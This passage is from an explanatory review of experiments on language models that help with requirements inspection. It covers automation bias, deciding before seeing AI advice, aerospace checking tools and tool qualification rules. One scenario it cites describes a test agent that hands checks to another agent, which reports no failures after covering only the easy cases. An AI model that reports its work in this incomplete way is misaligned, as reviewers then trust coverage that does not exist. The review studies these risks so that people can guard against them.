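ChatGPT made almost no difference to how well students distinguished harmful smells from harmless ones. However, the researchers scored this only for the smells each student had found. If students with ChatGPT missed the subtler smells, they were judged on an easier set, and the similar scores could hide poorer judgement.

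Inspection took about as long with ChatGPT as without it. Students who took longer detected smells less accurately, just as slow decisions were more often wrong in the tracing logs. Broccia and colleagues suspect that able or motivated students were both faster and more accurate. If so, hurrying would not make slower students more accurate.

### Did starting with ChatGPT slow down learning?

Both groups scored better in the second session. According to the published estimates, students who started without ChatGPT improved their detection by about 12%, and those who started with it by only 6% or 7% (the paper gives both figures). Broccia and colleagues conclude that early reliance on a language model may keep novices from learning to inspect, and they advise teachers to begin with manual inspection.

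Those estimates hold ChatGPT use constant, so they are not the changes in the students' actual scores. One group went from working alone to working with ChatGPT, while the other went the opposite way. If ChatGPT costs 8 points, it hides 8 points of the first group's progress and adds 8 to the second group's apparent progress. The researchers had to separate this effect from any difference in learning, and the design gives them almost no means of doing so. Suppose the average scores were as follows (the numbers are invented):

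| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Started without ChatGPT | 50 | 52 |
| Started with ChatGPT | 42 | 55 |

One explanation is that using ChatGPT lowers scores by 8 points and slows learning, so that practice raises the first group's score by 10 points and the second group's by only 5. But the same four numbers would also result if ChatGPT lowered scores by 5.5 points, practice raised everyone's by 7.5, and the second group started out 2.5 points weaker. The researchers balanced the groups only on students' self-rated experience, a measure they describe as coarse. Testing everyone without ChatGPT before and after the experiment would distinguish between the two explanations.

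The worry about learning is still reasonable, because other studies support it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI. In one study, after doctors began to use AI routinely to spot adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous), their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people wrote an essay from a set of documents. When people had plenty of time, those who had a chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who had none.

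### Did the students trust ChatGPT too much?

Broccia and colleagues suggest that automation bias plausibly explains the lower detection scores, because students may have left part of the inspection to ChatGPT and read the requirements less closely themselves.

The experiment did not test whether over-reliance caused the loss. Students reported roughly how many requirements they had used ChatGPT for, but the researchers did not measure how often its advice was wrong or how often students followed it. If over-reliance were the cause, the heaviest users should have done worst, but the amount of use made no visible difference. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because it is based on rough estimates from 34 people.

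Other explanations fit the results equally well. ChatGPT may have used a broader definition of ambiguity than the one on the students' sheet. A student who pasted in one requirement at a time would have got no help with contradictions between requirements, since ChatGPT would have had only one side of each. Switching between windows may have distracted students. Scoring ChatGPT's own answers on the two documents could have shown whether students did worse than ChatGPT alone.

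*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on judging tissue samples, shows how to measure automation bias. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first on their own and then with AI advice. A case counted as automation bias only if the first estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the AI's answer was wrong, and the final answer was wrong too. An inspection experiment could measure it the same way by having students mark every requirement before and after consulting ChatGPT.

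#### Crowd workers and specialists

In a trial reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and put errors in some of them. Some participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work rejected fewer wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the trial as evidence of automation bias.

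The safety report's summary omits that these participants also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). The extra work made people more reluctant to object but no less accurate. Participants who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures, which is clearer evidence of over-reliance. But everyone in the trial received suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

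Participants in the trial caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules, although the rules were on the screen. Requirements reviewers probably have a similar difficulty, since a misspelt unit is much easier to notice than a limit that misstates the client's need.

Specialists doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested crowd workers, or gave specialists a task unlike their job. The few that tested specialists on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none also tested specialists on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the advice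 carefully. Their argument relies on counting a small number of studies, and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

Students inspecting a game specification for a course bonus are more like the crowd workers than the specialists, so ChatGPT may do less harm to an engineer's review of a real project. Expertise doesn't remove the bias, though. According to Sánchez, people who read mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians with training in AI. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies.

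#### Relying on agents and on second models

Reviewers increasingly supervise software that acts on its own. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists 12 ways engineers might rely too much on agents that write and run tests. For example, they might accept the agent's choice of what to test, treat its summary as evidence, or assume it will ask for help when it needs to. In Enoiu's scenario, the requirements for an industrial control system change, and one agent delegates some of the new checks to another. The second agent reports no failures, but it has covered only the simplest cases.

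The paper contains no experiment, and Enoiu calls the list a working list. The measurements Enoiu suggests, such as how often people accept incorrect claims or look at the evidence behind them, would have been useful in the Florence experiment.

Giving the review to a second language model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note wrongly said that the code contained a safety check, the share of real flaws the models found fell by as much as 19 percentage points. When a note wrongly said that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

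Liu and Gao did not test whether people behave the same way. If they do, wrongly flagging a requirement is less dangerous than wrongly clearing it, and a reviewer may assume that an unflagged requirement has been cleared.

### Novices, simple requirements and older models

Besides the small sample, Broccia and colleagues list several limits. The participants were undergraduates with little inspection experience. They rated their English at 3.5 out of 5 on average, so some may have had trouble with the text. The requirements were simpler than industrial ones and each had at most one smell, so a student who had found one could stop looking. On a real project, a requirement may have more than one problem, such as a weak verb and a contradiction with a rule 40 pages later.

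The list of types also made the task narrow. A word list could find many of the smells, such as weak verbs and optional parts. The students did not have to notice that a rule was missing or that the client wanted something else, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether ChatGPT helps or hinders the search for those defects.

The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have since come out. A better model might turn the small loss in Florence into a gain. It might also make people check less, because they would catch fewer errors. Only a new experiment with people could show which effect is stronger.

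### When a language model helped with conflicting rules

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, found a large benefit in a different task, in which experts in law, ethics and psychology had to repair conflicting rules for a care robot and for a drone that monitors forests. In one example, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes if the user falls, but another rule forbids it to call within two minutes if the emergency is minor.

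A model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events, found the conflicts. It reported each one as a bare list of events, which is hard for a lawyer or an ethicist to interpret. A language model then described the situation in ordinary language, named the rules involved and suggested two ways to fix them. Each group had 25 minutes per task:

| Task | Conflicts resolved | Time | Attempts |
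|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, without the language model | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Drone, without the language model | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| Robot, with the language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Drone, with the language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that time and attempts both fell by 63% with ChatGPT, which matches the table if one counts them per resolved conflict. The two groups were small, and both used ChatGPT in their first task but not in their second. Practice should have helped them in the second task, which makes the result more convincing, but tiredness would have hurt their performance in it.

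A larger weakness is that the study counted a conflict as resolved once the model checker stopped reporting it. Deleting the rule about minor emergencies would count as a resolution, but the robot would then call for emergency support after every stumble. The study did not assess whether the experts' repairs were good rules.

#### Is help better for resolving than for detecting?

The two experiments might suggest that a language model is more useful for resolving a known problem than for finding one, but they also differ in how easily people could check the language model's answers. The experts did not need the language model to find anything, and the model checker tested each repair straight away, so a bad suggestion only meant one more attempt. In Florence, students could check ChatGPT's answer only by reading the requirement themselves, a skill they were still learning. Liu and Gao cite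 research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone.

Studies in medicine show the opposite pattern. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored about the same with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently failed to use good advice, which is the reverse of automation bias.

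It therefore seems more useful to ask whether the tool is accurate at the particular job and whether the reviewer can easily check its answer. An explanation of a proven conflict is fairly easy to check, because the reviewer can compare it with the two rules. Someone who knows what the client wants can often judge a suggested repair quickly as well. A claim that a requirement has no defects is much harder to check, since the reviewer has to repeat the whole inspection.

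### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Broccia and colleagues recommend that inspectors first look for defects manually and use a language model only afterwards, for instance to refine their reasons. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives similar advice for reviewing code, after an experiment in which automatically generated reviews saved reviewers no time.

Commit-first review turns this advice into a fixed procedure. The reviewer records a verdict, sees the tool's answer, and may then change the verdict. In the version for accountants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), the screen hides the model's output until the accountant has entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a level of confidence.

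Ambiguity is another reason to decide before consulting the tool. After reading the tool's explanation that "it" means the file, a reader may not notice that "it" could also mean the record. If readers write down their own interpretation first and it differs from the tool's, they have found a possible ambiguity.

There is reasonably good evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's advice reduces over-reliance, but the gain in accuracy is small. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 crowd workers to pick out the ingredient of a meal with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or ask for it. When the AI was wrong, participants in these slower designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64%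 for those who saw the advice immediately. People who had no AI still did best on those questions, and overall the slower designs were no more accurate than immediate advice. The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested commit-first review by itself, with specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to decide first:

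| | Saw the AI's answers from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI reported a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The radiologists who decided first agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. By these figures, deciding first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are within the margin of error, so this threshold is very rough. The AI in this experiment was right 94% of the time. About half of the flags that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 raised on the NASA requirements were wrong, so a reviewer judging flags like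 those would have more to gain from deciding first.

Deciding first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists rarely changed their answers on the second look. They changed 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A requirements reviewer who behaved like this would dismiss a correct flag without asking the client what the sentence meant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats it as an open question whether recording a first answer reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong view.

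The benefit also depends on having enough time. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people with 30 minutes tended to write better essays if they worked alone for the first two thirds of the time, whether or not they got the chatbot afterwards. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did better. Writing an essay is very different from inspecting requirements, but reviewers often work to a deadline too.

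A reviewer who decides first also has to read every requirement, not only the flagged ones. The reviewer may then catch defects that the tool missed, but the tool no longer saves any reading.

None of these experiments on deciding before consulting an AI used requirements. A repeat of the Florence experiment could include a group that marks the whole document before opening ChatGPT. The first set of marks would also show how often students gave up a correct answer after consulting ChatGPT.

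## Organising expert review in aerospace and other safety-critical work

The requirements for a spacecraft fill several long documents, usually one for the whole system and one for each subsystem, such as power or thermal control. In 2026 the German Aerospace Center presented a tool that extracts the requirements from these documents and checks them before a reviewer sees the results. In *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues explain how the tool divides the work between fixed rules, language models and people.

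### Fixed rules for structure, language models for wording

The researchers first had a language model read whole documents, but this cost too much and the model hallucinated more as the prompts grew. In the final design, a model is given only a short sample of each document and writes search patterns for its numbering, headings and "shall" statements. A program then applies these patterns to every page and stores the requirements in a database.

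The rule-based path checks the database without interpreting any text. It reports duplicate identifiers, missing system requirements that subsystem requirements cite as parents, and system requirements that no subsystem covers.

The language-model path checks one requirement at a time. For each ambiguity, it returns the exact phrase, a type such as "vague term", a reason and a confidence score. It also checks whether the requirement is testable and returns a minimal rewording if it isn't. A separate step compares requirements numerically to find duplicates with different wording.

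Reviewers can correct the extraction, fix a cited parent requirement, split a group of supposed duplicates, and accept, edit or dismiss each flag. The system stores every decision with its reason and rebuilds the links and reports when a reviewer changes a requirement.

Real space requirements are usually confidential and often subject to export controls, so the researchers tested the system on an invented mission with 225 requirements in six documents:

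| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting requirements | 218 of 225 correct (97%) |
| Finding identifiers used twice | 4 of 4 |
| Following links to parents | All except two, which extraction errors broke |
| Ambiguity, with DeepSeek v3.1 | Missed 15 ambiguous requirements, wrongly flagged 31 clear ones |
| Ambiguity, with Llama 3.3 70B | Missed 60, wrongly flagged 5 |

The published scores imply that about 90 of the 225 requirements were ambiguous. If so, DeepSeek found 83% of them, and 71% of its flags were correct. Llama found 33%, and 86% of its flags were correct. Three other models scored between these two overall. The results for testability were broadly similar, and Llama again missed the most. Ben Slimene and colleagues report no scores for the check for duplicates with different wording.

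The seven extraction errors matter despite their small number. A requirement that the program skipped or merged with its neighbour may have no separate entry, so a reviewer who works only from the database can't see the error. Comparing the database with each document's own numbering would expose most of these cases.

Ben Slimene and colleagues suggest using a model that flags a lot during drafting and one that flags less once the documents are stable. That would reduce false flags, but it would also miss more of the defects introduced by late edits, at the stage when repairs cost most. Since the system already stores every dismissal, it could instead keep the sensitive model and hide flags that a reviewer has dismissed, unless the text has changed.

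### One expert and GPT-5 as the reference

One human expert and GPT-5 each labelled all 225 requirements by the same written rules, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. They sensibly planned to stop and refine the rules if agreement was weak and, if it was moderate, to also spot-check about 10% of the labels on which the two agreed. But they don't report the level of agreement, so it isn't clear which part of the plan applied.

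The agreement figures they do publish are for groups of models, with and without the final labels. Agreement was highest for the communications document (kappa 0.7 to 0.8) and lower for the system and software documents (0.4 to 0.5). They conclude that the flags are good enough for sorting requirements but not for accepting any automatically. This seems right, although agreement between models is weak evidence of how closely two engineers would agree.

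The reference may also favour the models because they received the same labelling rules as GPT-5, including an instruction to use no outside knowledge. An engineer who knows that two teams use a term differently would call a requirement containing it ambiguous even if the text looked clear. The test also measured only the raw flags, so it doesn't show how well reviewers used their power to overrule them.

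### The Karlsruhe tool and its 0.97

The German Aerospace Center's rule-based checks find broken links and repeated identifiers, but they can't detect when two documents set incompatible limits for the same quantity. *Observable Consistency Checking across Requirements and Models* (Liu, Tyszberowicz and Beckert) describes a tool from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that looks for such conflicts. A language model extracts each measurable quantity and its limits. The tool then groups names that seem to refer to the same quantity, and an SMT solver checks whether any set of values satisfies all the limits.

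In their example, a mechanical requirement keeps the driver's "pedal effort" between 0 and 300 newtons, and an electronic one keeps the "measured pedal force" between 400 and 500. The tool treats the two names as one quantity, so the solver reports a contradiction. The system includes a booster that amplifies the driver's effort, so a brake engineer would first ask where the sensor sits. If it measures the force after the booster, 150 newtons at the pedal could properly produce 450 at the sensor, and the requirements would not conflict.

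Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that the tool detected inconsistencies in industrial data with an accuracy of 0.97. That figure matches the average score for a different task, grouping synonyms in seven small sets of requirements about brakes. ChatGPT wrote all 84 requirements in those sets.

The tool gave the expected answer on whether each set was consistent for all seven sets, and two chatbots did so for five. The expected answers are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues say they planted at least one contradiction in every set, but they count the chatbots' verdict of "inconsistent" as wrong for two sets.

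The industrial data consisted of 151 requirements from a European research project on electric vehicles. The tool and both chatbots found them consistent, so the test did not show that the tool can find a real industrial inconsistency. The tool also returns "consistent" when it fails to recognise two names for one quantity, because it treats them as separate quantities, whose limits can't clash. The tool can in principle compare requirements with design models too, but the experiments used only requirements documents.

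One expert took more than two days to check the seven small sets by hand. The tool took about two minutes, and a second expert then spent about an hour validating its results. The hour is the fairer measure of the time needed with the tool, although the second expert started from finished answers and may have accepted some that an independent check would have questioned. Liu and colleagues say that experts still need to settle borderline cases and approve the synonym groups, and in the brake example the whole result depends on that approval.

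### The Competence Shadow argument

One of the two Karlsruhe experts worked from scratch and the other from the tool's answers. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this difference can matter more than the quality of the AI in safety analysis, where engineers list the ways a system could cause harm.

Siddique names four effects of starting from an AI's list. Engineers think within its categories, check its entries instead of looking for others, and doubt their own findings when the AI did not make them. Managers shorten the schedule because the AI was fast. In Siddique's model, these effects multiply.

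Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. After the four effects, the reviewer has only this chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086

Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%. Similar formulas cover the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Hazards found, according to the formulas |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
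| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer analyses, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer analyses first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures are calculated from values that Siddique chose as plausible illustrations and says nobody has measured in safety engineering. The ranking also depends on details of the formulas. Three engineers without any AI would score 88% too, so the AI adds almost nothing to the arrangement with that score. The 90% assumes the engineer who goes first has the full time available, although Siddique's description says schedule pressure applies there as well. With the same 40% cut in time as in the second row, that arrangement would find 67%.

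The paper also says that letting the AI draft first is safe only if it finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of 84%.

The data that Siddique cites come from other kinds of work. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond its abilities. That shows the choice of task matters, but it is weak evidence about who should look first. Deciding first did not make the veterinary radiologists more accurate, but they were judging a fixed list of findings, and Siddique expects the most harm when people have to think of new ones.

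### Five choices in a review process

A team that uses a checker has to settle who looks first, what the reviewer sees, who may dismiss a flag, who signs and what record to keep. The evidence is thin for all of them:

| Choice | Best evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks first | People who decide before seeing an AI's answer follow wrong advice less often, with little change in overall accuracy | Any test on requirements |
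| What the reviewer sees | Demanding a concrete situation for each conflict cut the reports on OpenAI's rules from 221 to 13 and raised the confirmed conflicts from 3 to 5 | Whether reviewers judge such reports more accurately |
| Who may dismiss a flag | Students correcting trace links removed many true ones | Whether a second reader would catch such mistakes |
| Who signs | None | Whether signing makes people check more carefully |
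| What record to keep | Logs of 13 students showed how good lists got worse | Whether keeping records improves later reviews |

Before anyone opens the tool, a team could read in full only the documents where the tool is weakest. In the German Aerospace Center's test, these were the system and thermal documents, which use broader policy wording and conditions that depend on the surrounding text.

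A reviewer needs enough information to check a flag without trusting it. The exact phrase and the two readings are useful because the reviewer can compare them with the requirement. A confidence score is less useful until someone has checked that flags with high scores are right more often than flags with low ones, and Ben Slimene and colleagues publish no such check. A question with two fixed answers, like Kiro's, is quick to answer but can leave out a better third option.

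A second person should reread dismissed flags, because a wrongly dismissed defect then looks the same as a sound requirement. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses 15% of the real defects a tool flags, about the rate seen with trace links, a second reader with the same error rate would cut the loss to about 2%. In practice the loss would fall less, because two people with the same background tend to share assumptions. A programmer or tester would therefore be a better second reader than another systems engineer. The requirement's author should explain its intended meaning, but is badly placed to judge whether others could read it differently.

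A sign-off is informative only if it records what the reviewer read, because a signature on the finished document could mean that they read all 200 requirements or only reviewed the checker's 40 flags. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a paper on AI in aviation that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible and whether the expected human role is realistic, which it would not be for a reviewer given one afternoon to approve 2,000 requirements.

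Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even when engineers reasoned through one and only edited the other. An assessor can't tell them apart without a record of who or what produced each entry, and the same goes for requirements. The record should include the model version and prompt, any verdict the reviewer gave before seeing the tool's answer, every dismissed flag with its reason, and which unflagged requirements someone read. The German Aerospace Center's system stores the decisions and reasons, and its designers want to reuse them as reference labels. Reusing them is efficient, but a careless dismissal would become part of the standard for judging the next model.

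### Estimating what the tool missed

A team can estimate how many defects the tool missed by having someone read a random sample of the unflagged requirements, since a record of reviewed flags doesn't include those defects.

Suppose a tool leaves 300 requirements unflagged, and an engineer reads 60 of them and finds three defective. The defect rate in the sample is 5%, so the team should expect about 15 defective requirements among the 300, including 12 among the 240 that nobody has read.

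The estimate is rough, because the sample is compatible with anywhere from 4 to 39 defects in the 300 at 95% confidence, but it can still be used to estimate recall. If reviewers confirmed 45 real defects among the flags, the tool found about 45 of 60, or 75%, with a plausible range of 54% to 92%.

Unflagged requirements may still contain defects even if reviewers find none in a sample. If 5% of 300 unflagged requirements were defective, a random sample of 60 would contain no defects about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So after a clean sample of 60, up to about 15 defects among the 300 remain plausible at 95% confidence. By a quick rule, the defect rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n after a clean sample of n, which also gives 15. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample covering a fifth of the list, gives 13.

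At the reading speed and Bosch repair time used in the first section, reading the other 240 requirements would take 20 hours and repairing their 12 expected defects would take 132 hours, so the team should read all 240. If the sample contains no defects, the decision to read the rest depends more on the harm a defect could cause in use.

The method works only under certain conditions:

- **Random choice.** If the engineer picks the requirements that look interesting, the defect rate in the sample says nothing reliable about the rest.
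- **A careful reader.** If the reader catches only three quarters of the defects, three found means about four in the sample and 20 in all. Planting a few known defects in the sample would show how many the reader catches.
- **Defects within one requirement.** A sample won't reveal a missing requirement, and it will seldom contain both halves of a contradiction.

Sampling the unflagged requirements would have distinguished the two models in the German Aerospace Center's test. By the counts implied above, Llama left about 190 requirements unflagged, of which 60 were ambiguous. A sample of 40 would have contained about 13 ambiguous requirements, compared with about five in a sample of the same size from DeepSeek's unflagged requirements. On a real project, which has no reference labels, such a sample may be the only warning that a model misses most of the defects. None of the systems described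 here includes one, although the plan for the reference labels has a similar 10% spot-check.

### When a person's review replaces tool qualification

Aviation has formal rules on when a team may rely on a tool. Developers of airborne software usually follow the DO-178C standard, which sets objectives for reviewing and testing requirements, design and code. A companion document, DO-330, covers **tool qualification**, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C as stating that qualification should give at least as much confidence as the work the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.

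A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to replace or shorten a required activity and nobody verifies the output. How strict the qualification must be depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is, from level A (the most critical) to level D. EASA's guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which accepts DO-330 as one way to comply, sets out five qualification levels, with 1 the strictest:

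| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also relies on the tool to reduce other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A requirements checker belongs in the second or third row if the team relies on it. A tool that rewrites requirements is harder to place, because the text it writes is not part of the airborne software, but a mistake in that text could end up in the software.

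Whether human review removes the need for qualification depends on what the reviewers read. If engineers review every requirement as the standard demands and use the flags only as extra hints, the checker doesn't replace any of the required review and doesn't need qualification. The same applies to a model that drafts requirements, provided people review each one in full.

If engineers read only the flagged requirements, they verify only part of the tool's output, because the team also relies on the absence of flags on the others. EASA's 2026 paper says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone verifies their outputs "fully and independently", and that otherwise the qualification should match the risk. Checking a sample of 60 out of 300 requirements provides useful evidence but is not full verification. A reviewer who starts from the tool's answers may not count as independent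 either, though the paper doesn't define the term.

Qualifying a language model as a checker would be difficult under rules written for conventional software. Claude Opus 4.7's recall varied widely between runs of the same prompt, so a team would have to decide which run represents the tool. It would also have to decide whether the old evidence still applies to a new model version.

Standards for AI-based tools are still in preparation. The main international text is ISO/IEC 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a planned specification. The comment period on its third part, a set of examples, closed in April 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop, still lists the specification as a draft and notes that its Appendix C covers how to classify and qualify AI tools. The slides also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, with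 publication planned for the end of 2026. For cars, the existing document on AI safety, BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

Siddique objects that the ISO/IEC draft treats each output as correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors. Under that approach, a plausible but incomplete list of hazards would not count as a malfunction, even though it could stop an engineer from looking further. The objection applies less to the airborne rules, which already treat a missed error as a tool failure, but those rules don't cover whether the tool makes human reviewers less effective. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including who looks first and how much time they have. Assessors would need to know how well reviewers perform under each arrangement, which has not yet been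 measured for safety analysis or requirements.
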